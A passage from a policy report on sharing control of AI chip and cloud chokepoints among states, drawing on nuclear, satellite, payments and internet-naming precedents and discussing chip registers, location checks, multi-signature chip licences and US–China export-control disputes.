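An IAEA member can buy fuel from the bank at the market price if its normal supply has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The member must have full safeguards in force and no unresolved finding against it. The IAEA owns the fuel, and its director-general applies criteria that the board set in advance. Neither Washington nor Moscow can refuse a particular buyer on its own. However, the fuel is stored in landlocked Kazakhstan, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. Unlike the suppliers' group, the bank shifts power to buyers, though only a little.

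### Three governments and one enrichment company

Urenco comes closer to joint control of a working chokepoint company. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to jointly develop the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the remaining third. A committee of the three governments supervises the company on matters such as safeguards and technology transfer. The committee decides unanimously, so any of the three governments can block a decision.

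All three gained by sharing the cost and becoming less dependent on the United States, then the main supplier of enriched uranium to the West. West Germany also got enrichment without the alarm that a purely German plant would have caused among its neighbours. The weakness of the arrangement was that more partners and contractors meant more places from which secrets could leak. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

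ASML, which depends on German and American suppliers, is the obvious candidate for similar treatment. A committee of the Dutch, German and American governments could supervise its exports. If the committee copied Urenco's unanimity rule, Germany would gain a veto and the United States would keep the one it has in practice. The Dutch would benefit only if the committee's decisions also bound the United States, so that it could no longer add conditions after all three governments had approved a sale.

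### Satellites under a shrinking American vote

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and had the only Western rockets that could put them into high orbit. Although it could have built a national system and sold the service, it helped found Intelsat in 1964, an international consortium that owned the satellites and let its members use them. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, represented the United States. It managed the system and began with more than half of the votes. Important decisions also needed some votes from other members, so Comsat could block any decision but could not make the important ones alone.

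The other members accepted this only as an interim arrangement. The permanent agreement of 1971 tied each member's votes to its use of the system and capped them at 40 per cent of the total. The cap alone would still have left Comsat with a veto, because important decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. The negotiators therefore agreed that a proposal could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their shares. Large users kept most of the influence, but no single member, including the United States, could block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted.

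The United States had a practical reason to share control of satellite communications. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign telephone administrations, most of them state monopolies, controlled the other end. Without their cooperation, the United States could not have connected satellite calls abroad.

When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their own communications satellite, the United States agreed only on condition that they not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and the resulting rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979. If the United States offered to share decisions about chips but kept the foreign direct product rule, its partners might likewise try to do without American parts.

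### Shared ownership without protection

Banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT in Belgium in 1973 to carry payment instructions between them. Several European banks were worried about depending on a private network that a New York bank was building. SWIFT is a cooperative owned by its member banks, which hold shares in proportion to their use and elect its directors. The central banks of the largest economies oversee it. This makes SWIFT a good test of whether dispersed ownership is enough to stop one state from using a chokepoint.

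After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed transaction records from SWIFT, a European company that kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 Congress was preparing to penalise SWIFT and its directors if they went on serving Iranian banks under sanctions. The European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect those banks, and it did. American and European policy agreed then, but in 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The EU opposed this and forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks, citing the stability of the financial system.

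The banks that own SWIFT need access to dollars, which the United States controls, and no change in SWIFT's voting rules would have altered this. ASML and TSMC similarly depend on American components and software, so giving foreign governments seats on their boards would do very little to protect buyers while the United States could still threaten the companies.

### Giving up the last word on internet names

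Every internet address ends in a label such as .com or .in, and computers around the world use a master list to find the addresses under each label. From 1998 ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinated the list under contract to the US Commerce Department, which had to approve each change. By withholding approval, the department could in principle have kept another country's addresses from working properly, but it treated the approvals as routine.

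In March 2014 the department announced it would give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas declined to stop the handover. ICANN's board now answers to groups representing network operators, businesses, users and governments, which can together remove directors or reject a budget. Maas and Villalobos (2023) note in *International AI Institutions* that at least one writer has proposed ICANN as a model for governing AI.

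On Pettit's view of domination, the change mattered even if the United States had never refused an entry, because it could no longer do so. But the power was also easy to give up because it had gone unused. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had strengthened calls to put internet naming under the United Nations, and by acting first the United States kept governments from taking charge. It also kept some legal reach, since ICANN still operates under American law. Power over chip licences would be harder to give up, because BIS regularly uses it to refuse them.

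### When leaders agreed to share

| System | Who held the chokepoint | What they shared, or offered to | Decision rule | Did power move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | United States | Bomb-related plants and materials | No veto over punishment | No, the plan failed |
| NPT and IAEA | Nuclear-weapon states and fuel suppliers | Inspection and peaceful technology | Board majority, no veto | Over inspection, but not over weapons |
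| Nuclear Suppliers Group | A few exporting states | Export guidelines | Consensus | Among sellers only |
| IAEA fuel bank | A few enrichment suppliers | A reserve of reactor fuel | Criteria set in advance | Slightly, towards buyers |
| Urenco | United States, for the West | A rival technology | Unanimity of three governments | Yes, to those three |
| Intelsat | United States | Satellites, but not rockets | Weighted votes, later capped | Yes, over about a decade |
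| SWIFT | Member banks, with the United States controlling access to dollars | Ownership of the network | Directors elected by member banks | Not enough to resist sanctions |
| Internet naming | United States | Approval of changes to the master list | Board answerable to several groups | Yes, within American law |

When the leading state shared control, it got something it could not get alone. Intelsat gave the United States partners for its satellites, the NPT left the nuclear powers with fewer rivals, and the internet handover prevented a UN takeover. In 1946, many American officials thought their nuclear monopoly was more useful than anything they could get by sharing it. They also expected it to last longer, and the first Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of them.

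If an asset is hard to copy, members have good reason to stay in a sharing arrangement because they cannot get it elsewhere, but a leader that expects no competition has little reason to offer them anything. The best time to share may be when the leader is still ahead but can see others catching up. Chips may be approaching that point if the machine that former ASML engineers built in Shenzhen turns out to work. American officials could just as well conclude that they should tighten the controls while these still have an effect, as the MATCH Act's sponsors have.

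Countries accepted limits more readily when they gained access to the technology in return. States that renounced nuclear weapons kept a right to nuclear power, and Intelsat offered its members a network that most could never have built. The suppliers' group imposed restrictions on buyers and offered them little else, and they have resented it as a cartel for much of its history. Offering access is the easiest of the three conditions for a chip agreement to meet, because so many countries want chips. The hardest is ensuring that the leading country gains too, because the United States can use its chips without a foreign partner.

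Eight cases are too few to prove any of this, and each had its own causes. But they are evidence against the idea that a fair voting rule is enough. The IAEA's board, for example, has one of the fairest voting rules in the table but no authority over any country's nuclear weapons.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Hatz finds that most writers who study an "IAEA for AI" also stress how poorly the model fits. Some differences between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to control internationally, while others make it easier.

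Governments owned nearly all nuclear technology in its first decades, and its commercial value was uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe contrast this with AI, which private companies develop and businesses already use around the world. A limit on chips would therefore cost far more than a limit on plutonium, and shareholders as well as ministries would fight it. An agency would also have to bind Nvidia, TSMC and the cloud companies, whose interests differ from those of the governments that sign. Intelsat is a more useful precedent here than the IAEA, because it gave a private company a defined role under a treaty between states. Commercial demand also gives negotiators an advantage, because access to chips is worth more to most countries than access to reactor technology ever was, so they might accept more inspection in return.

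Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant can wipe a surface with a cloth and tell from the particles how far the operators enriched their uranium. Chips give off no radiation and keep no comparable trace of what they calculated last month. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while weaponised AI will probably be neither. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could still verify the largest training runs, because they use so many chips. Controlling a dangerous model after training is harder, because a thief can copy it in hours, which is impossible with plutonium, and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

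Once a state's nuclear forces can survive an attack and strike back, it gains little from more bombs, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau for AI. If each increase in ability brings a further military or economic advantage, the leader gives up more by stopping, and the runner-up has more reason to cheat. They also point out that governments had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities before they negotiated. AI has produced no disaster on that scale, and governments still disagree about how dangerous it is.

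Chips also go out of date quickly, so a stockpile protects a buyer less than a store of enriched uranium would. This gives an agency more leverage, but it is a problem for institutions that change as slowly as the IAEA. A 27-year wait to add eight seats is bad enough in nuclear policy. An AI agency that took even three years to revise its technical limits would be regulating equipment that the leading companies had already replaced.

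A chip bank modelled directly on the fuel bank would also fail because chips become obsolete. Low-enriched uranium stored in Kazakhstan can still fuel a reactor decades later, but stockpiled AI chips would lose much of their value within a few years, probably before any country faced the kind of cut-off they were meant to cover. A workable guarantee would have to give buyers a claim on each year's new production, or on computing time in data centres whose owners replace the chips anyway.

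## Joint control of cloud services and of chips already in use

Customers can rely on a promise of computing time only to the extent that the data-centre owner is free to keep it. Controls on tools and chips take effect mostly at the moment of sale. Once a lithography machine or a GPU has reached the buyer, the seller's government can withhold parts and repairs, but the equipment keeps working for some time. A cloud company, by contrast, keeps its equipment and rents out computing by the hour. It can close an account at any moment, leaving the customer without computing and perhaps without its data.

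Regulating cloud access gives a government more precise control than an export ban. It can have a single customer cut off, allow the service again a month later, and let a country use chips it would not want to export there. But the customer never has secure control of the chips, so in Pettit's terms it stays dominated even if nobody ever closes its account.

American companies hold most of this power. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Adding Oracle, SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce brings the American share to at least 74 per cent, while Alibaba of China had 4. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three largest at 63 per cent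 a year earlier, so they have lost about two points, but the newcomers to the top ten, SpaceX and Anthropic, are also American. The figures cover all cloud infrastructure, not just AI chips.

American law applies to these companies abroad. US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators with a warrant demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data are stored on a server in Frankfurt.

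### The International Criminal Court and its suppliers

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. The United States never joined it, and in February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to a copy of the story on the Nexa mailing list (2025).

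Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in touch with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. The two versions are compatible if only Khan lost his account. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it. Either way, Khan lost access to his email in the Netherlands because of an American order against him.

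In August 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's president, Tomoko Akane (OFAC, *International Criminal Court-related Designations*, 2026). By late September the court had stopped using Microsoft's software because it expected tougher sanctions (Nieuws.nl, *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole court. The measure cut the court off from American technology companies and gave American firms six months to wind down their business with it (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*, 2026).

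An exemption softened the sanctions considerably. The Treasury issued four general licences on the same day, including one for information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, says this licence lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. Xinhua and Sputnik are state news agencies of China and Russia, both American rivals, but neither had an obvious motive to make the sanctions look milder.

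The court may still buy American software for as long as the Treasury leaves the licence in place. A State Department spokesperson said the United States often grants such exemptions when they serve its economic and security interests. A separate licence for the court's general operations lasts 180 days, which the department said would give member states time to show progress on American concerns. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect usually means cutting somebody off, but here a time-limited licence puts pressure on more than a hundred governments before anyone loses service.

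### American rules on remote access

Washington can use sanctions to stop a cloud service outright, but its export controls generally don't cover renting out computing power. BIS has long held that such rental is not in itself an export, because the customer receives no controlled item. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore often rent one in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, unless the provider knew of certain military or weapons uses.

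President Biden's 2023 order on AI was meant to make such rentals visible. It called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, treats the order as proof that governments can run a reporting scheme of this kind. That overstates what the order showed, because the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

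The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend American licensing from the sale of chips to their remote use by letting BIS require a licence when a foreign user accesses a controlled chip over a network. If a Chinese company rented chips from a Malaysian company, BIS could still claim authority over their use, and the Malaysian government would have no say in how BIS exercised it. The bill would close a gap in the controls, but it would also strengthen the objection to control by one country.

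### European clouds

European governments have responded by looking for cloud services that the US government cannot switch off. France has the strictest standard, SecNumCloud, which requires protection from non-European law and caps the shares that non-European investors may hold in a provider. In October 2025 the European Commission published a system for its own cloud purchases that scores bidders on factors such as ownership, legal exposure and the origin of their technology.

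American companies have adapted their cloud services for Europe. Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and separate systems, but Amazon still owns it. French companies control two other ventures, S3NS and Bleu, which run Google and Microsoft technology respectively. This arrangement leaves customers less exposed to American law. If the United States ordered Google or Microsoft to cut off service, the French operator could keep existing servers running, but it would soon stop receiving software updates.

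Even full European ownership may not be enough. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of American sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), a report by the Russian trade publication CNews. A Dutch provider needs banks, software and other customers, and sanctions could cut it off from all of them. The European Union's blocking statute can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". Under the statute, ProcoliX would have had to choose which government to disobey, much as SWIFT did over Iran.

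The court's move away from Microsoft is also weak evidence about AI. Other suppliers can provide email and word processing, but several thousand advanced GPUs are harder to replace, because a European provider has to buy its chips from Nvidia or AMD, and those sales fall under American export law.

### What a joint cloud rule would need

If the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain agreed to make decisions about cloud customers together, they would need a common way to check who each customer is. Otherwise, a company refused in one country could open an account in another with looser checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes bank-style checks on a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. According to the paper, these checks should be feasible soon, but coordination between providers is the hard part.

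A shared refusal list would also make mistaken refusals more harmful. At present, a customer that Microsoft turns away by mistake can try a French or Japanese provider. If every provider applied the same decision, customers refused by mistake would be shut out along with evaders. Joint checks therefore need a better way to correct errors than separate checks do.

The members would also need a common threshold for reporting. One method is to count chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run) and issue a warning when a customer reaches some fraction of the limit. The provider can do this from its billing records, without looking at the customer's data or code. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A customer who bought 95,000 chip-hours from each of three providers would exceed that total without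 coming near it at any one provider, and only a body that added up the three accounts would detect it.

Somebody would then have to hold the combined records, which would show how much computing every large customer in the member countries buys. The members could limit the risk by pooling only identities and chip-hours, and only above a certain size. Providers can learn more from patterns of power use and network traffic. Software trained on such patterns has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

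Agreed grounds for refusal would matter more to customers than either of these. A short closed list might include a false identity, an unreported training run above the threshold, and a finding by the members that a customer was building a prohibited weapon. The list would have to exclude "contrary to the foreign policy of a member", because that ground could let one member cut off a customer such as the ICC against the wishes of the others. Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain jointly objected to the October sanctions, so a majority of the five members in this example would very probably have refused to cut off the court.

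The vote would have changed nothing by itself, because Microsoft would still have had to obey the US Treasury. For the joint rule to bind, the United States would have to exempt cloud providers from its own sanctions when they serve customers the members have approved. This would be the cloud equivalent of giving up the foreign direct product rule. The other members cannot solve the problem by acting without the United States, because their providers and China's together have at most about a quarter of the market.

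Finally, a refused customer would need an appeal to someone outside the provider's home state. The appeal's speed would matter as much as its independence. A chip buyer who wins after six months gets the chips late, but a hospital or start-up that loses its cloud service for six months may have to close. The rule could let providers suspend an account immediately in an emergency, but require them to restore it automatically after a few days unless the members confirmed the suspension, and to let the customer copy its data throughout. The June 2026 order against two American models would have been a fair test of such a rule.

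Washington would have one commercial reason to consider all this. The ICC dispute gave foreign ministries an argument for moving their data to another provider, and Microsoft and Amazon could answer that argument by pointing to an outside appeal. This benefit probably doesn't outweigh the value to the administration of a tool it has just used.

### Public computers under shared ownership

European governments already own supercomputers jointly. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU set up in 2018, buys them together with participating states. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. The EU and the countries that pay for a machine divide its computing time roughly in proportion to their contributions, and outside experts rank the researchers and companies that apply for the EU's share. The EU has also planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips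 each.

A Portuguese or Bulgarian laboratory can therefore use a machine that its own government could hardly have afforded, and no American company can close the laboratory's account. For public research, this arrangement may do more to spread access than any vote on export licences. It is also much easier to set up, because nobody has to give up power.

But EuroHPC decides only who uses its existing machines, not who may buy chips. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 10 of the 27 EU countries import advanced chips freely and capped imports by the other 17, including Portugal and Bulgaria. If the US had not withdrawn the rule, joint owners of a European computer would have faced different American limits depending on where they built it.

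Public computing is therefore most useful to countries that cannot afford their own chips, while those that can would gain more from a vote on the licences.

### A register of chips, and checks on where they are

Governments could also extend control to chips after their sale. The mildest step is an international register, which Sastry and colleagues proposed in 2024. The factory would give each AI chip an identity number, and every later owner would report buying, moving or scrapping it. The small number of factories would make this easier, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres. Customs records offer a partial check, because unusual flows of chips through a third country can reveal smuggling.

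If one government owned the register, it would know where everyone else's compute was. If several governments owned it jointly, each could at least check the entries against its own records and notice if another member altered them. The register would still be sensitive, both as commercial intelligence and as a list of targets in a war, so members might give exact addresses only to a few inspectors and publish only national totals.

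Owners can enter false information in a chip register, so several proposals add location checks. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer. The check cannot prove that a chip is far from the server, because the owner can delay the answer.

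Checking chips' locations would cost little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, and the H100 already has the protected circuitry a chip would need. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has built software for these checks that customers can choose to install.

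The check locates whatever device holds the secret key, so it fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine. It also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A customer in Shenzhen can rent an H100 over the internet while the chip stays in Kuala Lumpur, where the register lists it.

Under joint control, several states would run the servers that verify chip locations, and all of them would see the raw timing data. A country suspected of diverting chips could then ask another state to review the data. Some designs go further and disable any chip whose location cannot be verified, so a broken undersea cable could shut down a data centre.

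### Licences that need several signatures

A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to computing. If chips needed regularly renewed licences to keep running, whoever issued the licences would have the same power over hardware that the customer owns. A single government issuing them would hold that power alone. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggested that a large training run should start only after several parties had approved it, and later designs apply the same requirement to the chip's operating licence.

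The process would run as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it out with a request.
2. Each key-holder, an agency in one of the member states, checks the request and signs it or declines.
3. The chip checks the signatures against public keys that the factory built into it. The random number stops an owner from using an old licence twice.
4. If enough signatures are valid, the chip adds a fixed amount of computing to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, it slows down or stops.

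A chip can check that enough states have approved an action in two ways. In a multisignature scheme, each state has its own key and the chip counts the valid signatures it receives. In threshold signing, the states hold shares of a single key and use them to produce one signature together, without ever assembling the key. Threshold signing builds on a method for splitting secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To split the number 7 among five states so that any three can recover it, take the curve f(x) = 7 + 2x + x² and give the states its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three states can calculate f(0) = 7. The first three, for example, compute 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22. Two states can't do this, because infinitely many such curves pass through their two points. Real systems use much larger numbers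 and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

If a licence needs signatures from k of n key-holders, any k of them can authorise it, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing to sign. Requiring one more signature therefore makes the system harder for a few states to capture, but also reduces by one the number of states needed to block a licence.

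If a licence needs three of five signatures, any three states can authorise or block it. Control is fully joint, and each state scores 3/8 on both of Coleman's measures, the power to prevent a licence and the power to bring one about, as in the five-state vote on chip buyers. If a licence needs all five signatures, the system can be misused only if all five states act together, but any one state can stop it. Each state's power to prevent a licence is then 1, and its power to bring one about is 1/31.

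To estimate the size of the trade-off, suppose that each key-holder fails to sign one request in ten, because of a holiday, a cyberattack or a quarrel. Suppose also that each has a separate one-in-ten chance of falling under the control of somebody who wants to abuse the system.

| Signatures needed, of 5 | Fewest states that can block | Requests that succeed | Chance that abusers hold enough keys |
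|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring three signatures out of five looks like a good compromise, and unanimity looks unworkable for anything that needs regular renewal. But the last column assumes that each state gives in to pressure independently of the others. If the key-holders were the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, a government that could press two of the other four, as Washington did in 2023, would have its three signatures. Requiring a fourth signature would help somewhat. Choosing key-holders that do not all depend on the same ally would help more, though it would also make them more likely to disagree.

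The outcome of a deadlock depends on the default, as it does with votes on export licences. If chips stop working when their licence expires and renewal requires all five members to sign, any one member can shut down any chip by refusing. That is worse for users than the present arrangement, in which nobody can. The members could set different thresholds for different decisions. Approving a new cluster might take four signatures and renewing its licence only two, so that a working data centre would shut down only if at least four of the five withheld their signatures.

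### Which of these mechanisms exist

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those that bear on joint control fall out like this.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing and usage records, rough power monitoring, inspections on site, refusal of service by cloud companies |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Customer checks, chip registers, location checks by software |
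| Needs research and development | Meters and off-switches on the chip, proof of what a training run did |
| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must sign for |

The survey finds no prototype of the several-party system. Designers have not worked out how to store the keys, whom to appoint as signatories, what a chip should do when a signatory does not respond, or how long the signing would delay a run. Remote off-switches do a little better technically, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as politically speculative because many states would refuse to depend on them. The off-switches would take up little of the chip. One design spreads 10,000 small locks across it, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari suspects that locks of that size leave too little room for defences against tampering.

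Time is a bigger obstacle. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms, and four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began today, that point would come between 2032 and 2034. The chips now in data centres would never have the mechanisms. Meanwhile, more countries may learn to make advanced chips, and a manufacturer outside the agreement could leave the mechanisms out.

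For the next few years, joint control of installed chips would have to rest on paperwork, timing signals and inspections. This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because inspectors at uranium plants also have no remote off-switch, and states that could agree on a register and on who may inspect would have settled most of the political questions that cryptography leaves open.

### Who makes the chip and writes its software

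Shared keys protect a system only if the chip checks them. Nvidia writes the firmware, the built-in software that runs its chips, and a chip like the H100 accepts new firmware if Nvidia has signed it. If the licence check ran in firmware, the US government could order Nvidia to replace it with a version that skipped the check for the other signatories' keys, or one that shut the chip down on a hidden command. Five governments would go on signing licences without knowing that their signatures no longer controlled the chips.

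Putting the check into fixed circuitry would rule that out, but it would also make the public keys and any design flaw as permanent as the chip. The members could not easily replace the key of a state that left the agreement or had its key stolen.

Secret changes in the factory are the most serious threat. A state with the best laboratories can open a chip and alter its wiring, but it would have to do this chip by chip, while a back door inserted during design or manufacture affects the entire production run. Even the suspicion of a back door does damage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, and Nvidia denied that they did.

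Members could reduce these risks but not remove them. Engineers from any country can read published designs for the small security processor that would check licences. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and compare them with the published design. Members could also require several signatures on each firmware update, so that Nvidia alone could not change the rules. Ansari argues that such measures need only make tampering expensive for companies and visible when a state does it, which is the standard inspectors apply to nuclear material.

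Joint control would not oblige anyone to supply the next generation of chips. A government that lost a vote on licences for the current generation could refuse to export the next, and within a few years its partners would hold keys only to outdated chips.

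## China and other states outside the allied group

Most states could not expect even the keys to outdated chips. India, Brazil, Kenya and China would be applicants to an allied chip body, much as they now are to the US Commerce Department. Critics could fairly ask whether the body was a cartel, a group of sellers who agree on whom to refuse so that those buyers have nowhere else to go.

### The cartel objection

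The objection has three premises:

1. People whom a power affects should have a say in how its holders use it.
2. Most of the states that chip controls affect would not belong to the group.
3. Adding more suppliers to the group gives the outsiders no say.

If all three hold, sharing control among allies does nothing to answer the outsiders' complaint, and it may leave them with fewer sellers to try. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan vote independently, and each is equally likely to approve or refuse a sale. A joint office that required two of their three votes would permit fewer sales of immersion machines than if the Dutch and Japanese could each approve sales alone.

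But that compares the office with free competition between sellers, which buyers do not have now. The office would help buyers slightly compared with a rule that requires American consent as well as a supplier's, if the United States gave up its separate veto. Allies that share intelligence and have the same rivals will tend to vote alike rather than at random, which is bad for a Chinese buyer and probably makes little difference to a Brazilian one.

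The dispute is mainly about the premise that affected people deserve a say. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed something close to it in Shanghai in July 2026, when he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Some political theorists would give a say to everyone a decision affects, while others would give it only to those a rule commands. A Kenyan university that cannot buy chips is affected but not commanded, while a Malaysian data centre that needs American permission to resell its chips is both. On the narrower view, the objection fails against a plain refusal to sell but succeeds against the foreign direct product rule and conditions on resale.

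Defenders of an allied body can reply that its members would restrain one another. Eight American allies objected to the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and they might have stopped them if they had had a vote. But a member needs a reason to speak up for an outsider. The Dutch have a commercial reason to argue for Chinese chipmakers but not for Togo. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gave an exemption to India, which had a sponsor, but not to Pakistan, which had none.

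They can also argue that if the controls prevent a catastrophe, people in Nairobi benefit as much as people in The Hague. This is a good reply when members apply the controls consistently, but the United States has made it harder to use by licensing some advanced AI chips for China while demanding tighter tool controls from its allies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in November 2026, "That doesn't add up" (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

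The best reply is to open the group to any state that meets published criteria, because outsiders could then join by their own efforts. This works only if the criteria concern conduct, such as inspecting data centres and punishing smugglers, and not industrial capacity, such as a lithography industry, which a state can't acquire just by deciding to.

### China's position and its own chokepoints

China's government presents chip controls as political interference in trade. When senators planned to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill in July 2026, a Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington said that markets and business choices had shaped global supply chains. He told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, as Chow reports. The Chinese commerce ministry had warned in April that China would take "necessary measures" to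 protect its companies if the MATCH Act became law.

China's own controls are hard to reconcile with this. In October 2025 it announced rules on rare earths that covered foreign products made with Chinese material. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares their reach to American practice on semiconductors. The commerce ministry set the threshold at 0.1 per cent of a product's value, far below the usual American 25 per cent. A Dutch company that built Chinese magnets into a machine could have needed Beijing's permission to sell it to a factory in Arizona.

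China suspended those rules for a year after talks with the United States. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months, preserving part of a deal that followed a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is also suspended until 27 January 2027. Sales to American military users remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China also still requires case-by-case licences for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets.

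A two-month waiver lets goods flow while leaving the threat in place, as did the time-limited licence the US Treasury gave the International Criminal Court's suppliers. China has already shown that the threat works, since Washington dropped its 2025 controls on chip-design software in exchange for magnets. By Pettit's standard, both governments dominate the buyers who depend on them. China argues against American control but has not offered to share decisions about rare earths with anyone, so its argument does not amount to support for joint control.

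### Pressure on Japan and the Netherlands

Japan has felt Chinese pressure most. China began slowing mineral exports to Japan in late 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that shipments of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets stopped, hurting carmakers and others. In January 2026 China restricted dual-use exports to Japan without specifying the items (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). In June it barred 20 Japanese organisations from receiving such goods and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

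China says its export controls on Japan are meant to prevent "remilitarization" and stop Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons. They were not a response to Japan's chip-tool controls, but they show how China could respond to them. The tool industry is exposed because toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium compounds to protect them from the plasma. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Japan had asked the United States to press China over a possible yttrium shortage, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

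Japan's request for help suggests that Chinese pressure can make a middle power more dependent on Washington and so less likely to vote against it. That would weaken a joint body, but the weakness would not be visible in its voting rules.

In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. The chips cost pennies, but carmakers on several continents ran short because they could not replace them quickly. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it these powers.

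A year later the Netherlands was negotiating with both China and the United States. In a declaration on 25 November 2026, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers stressed the importance of their dialogue on export controls. The next day, Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the MATCH Act passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider European countermeasures. Ma, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, presents this as allied resistance to American hegemony, though one would also expect it from a small country that both powers can hurt.

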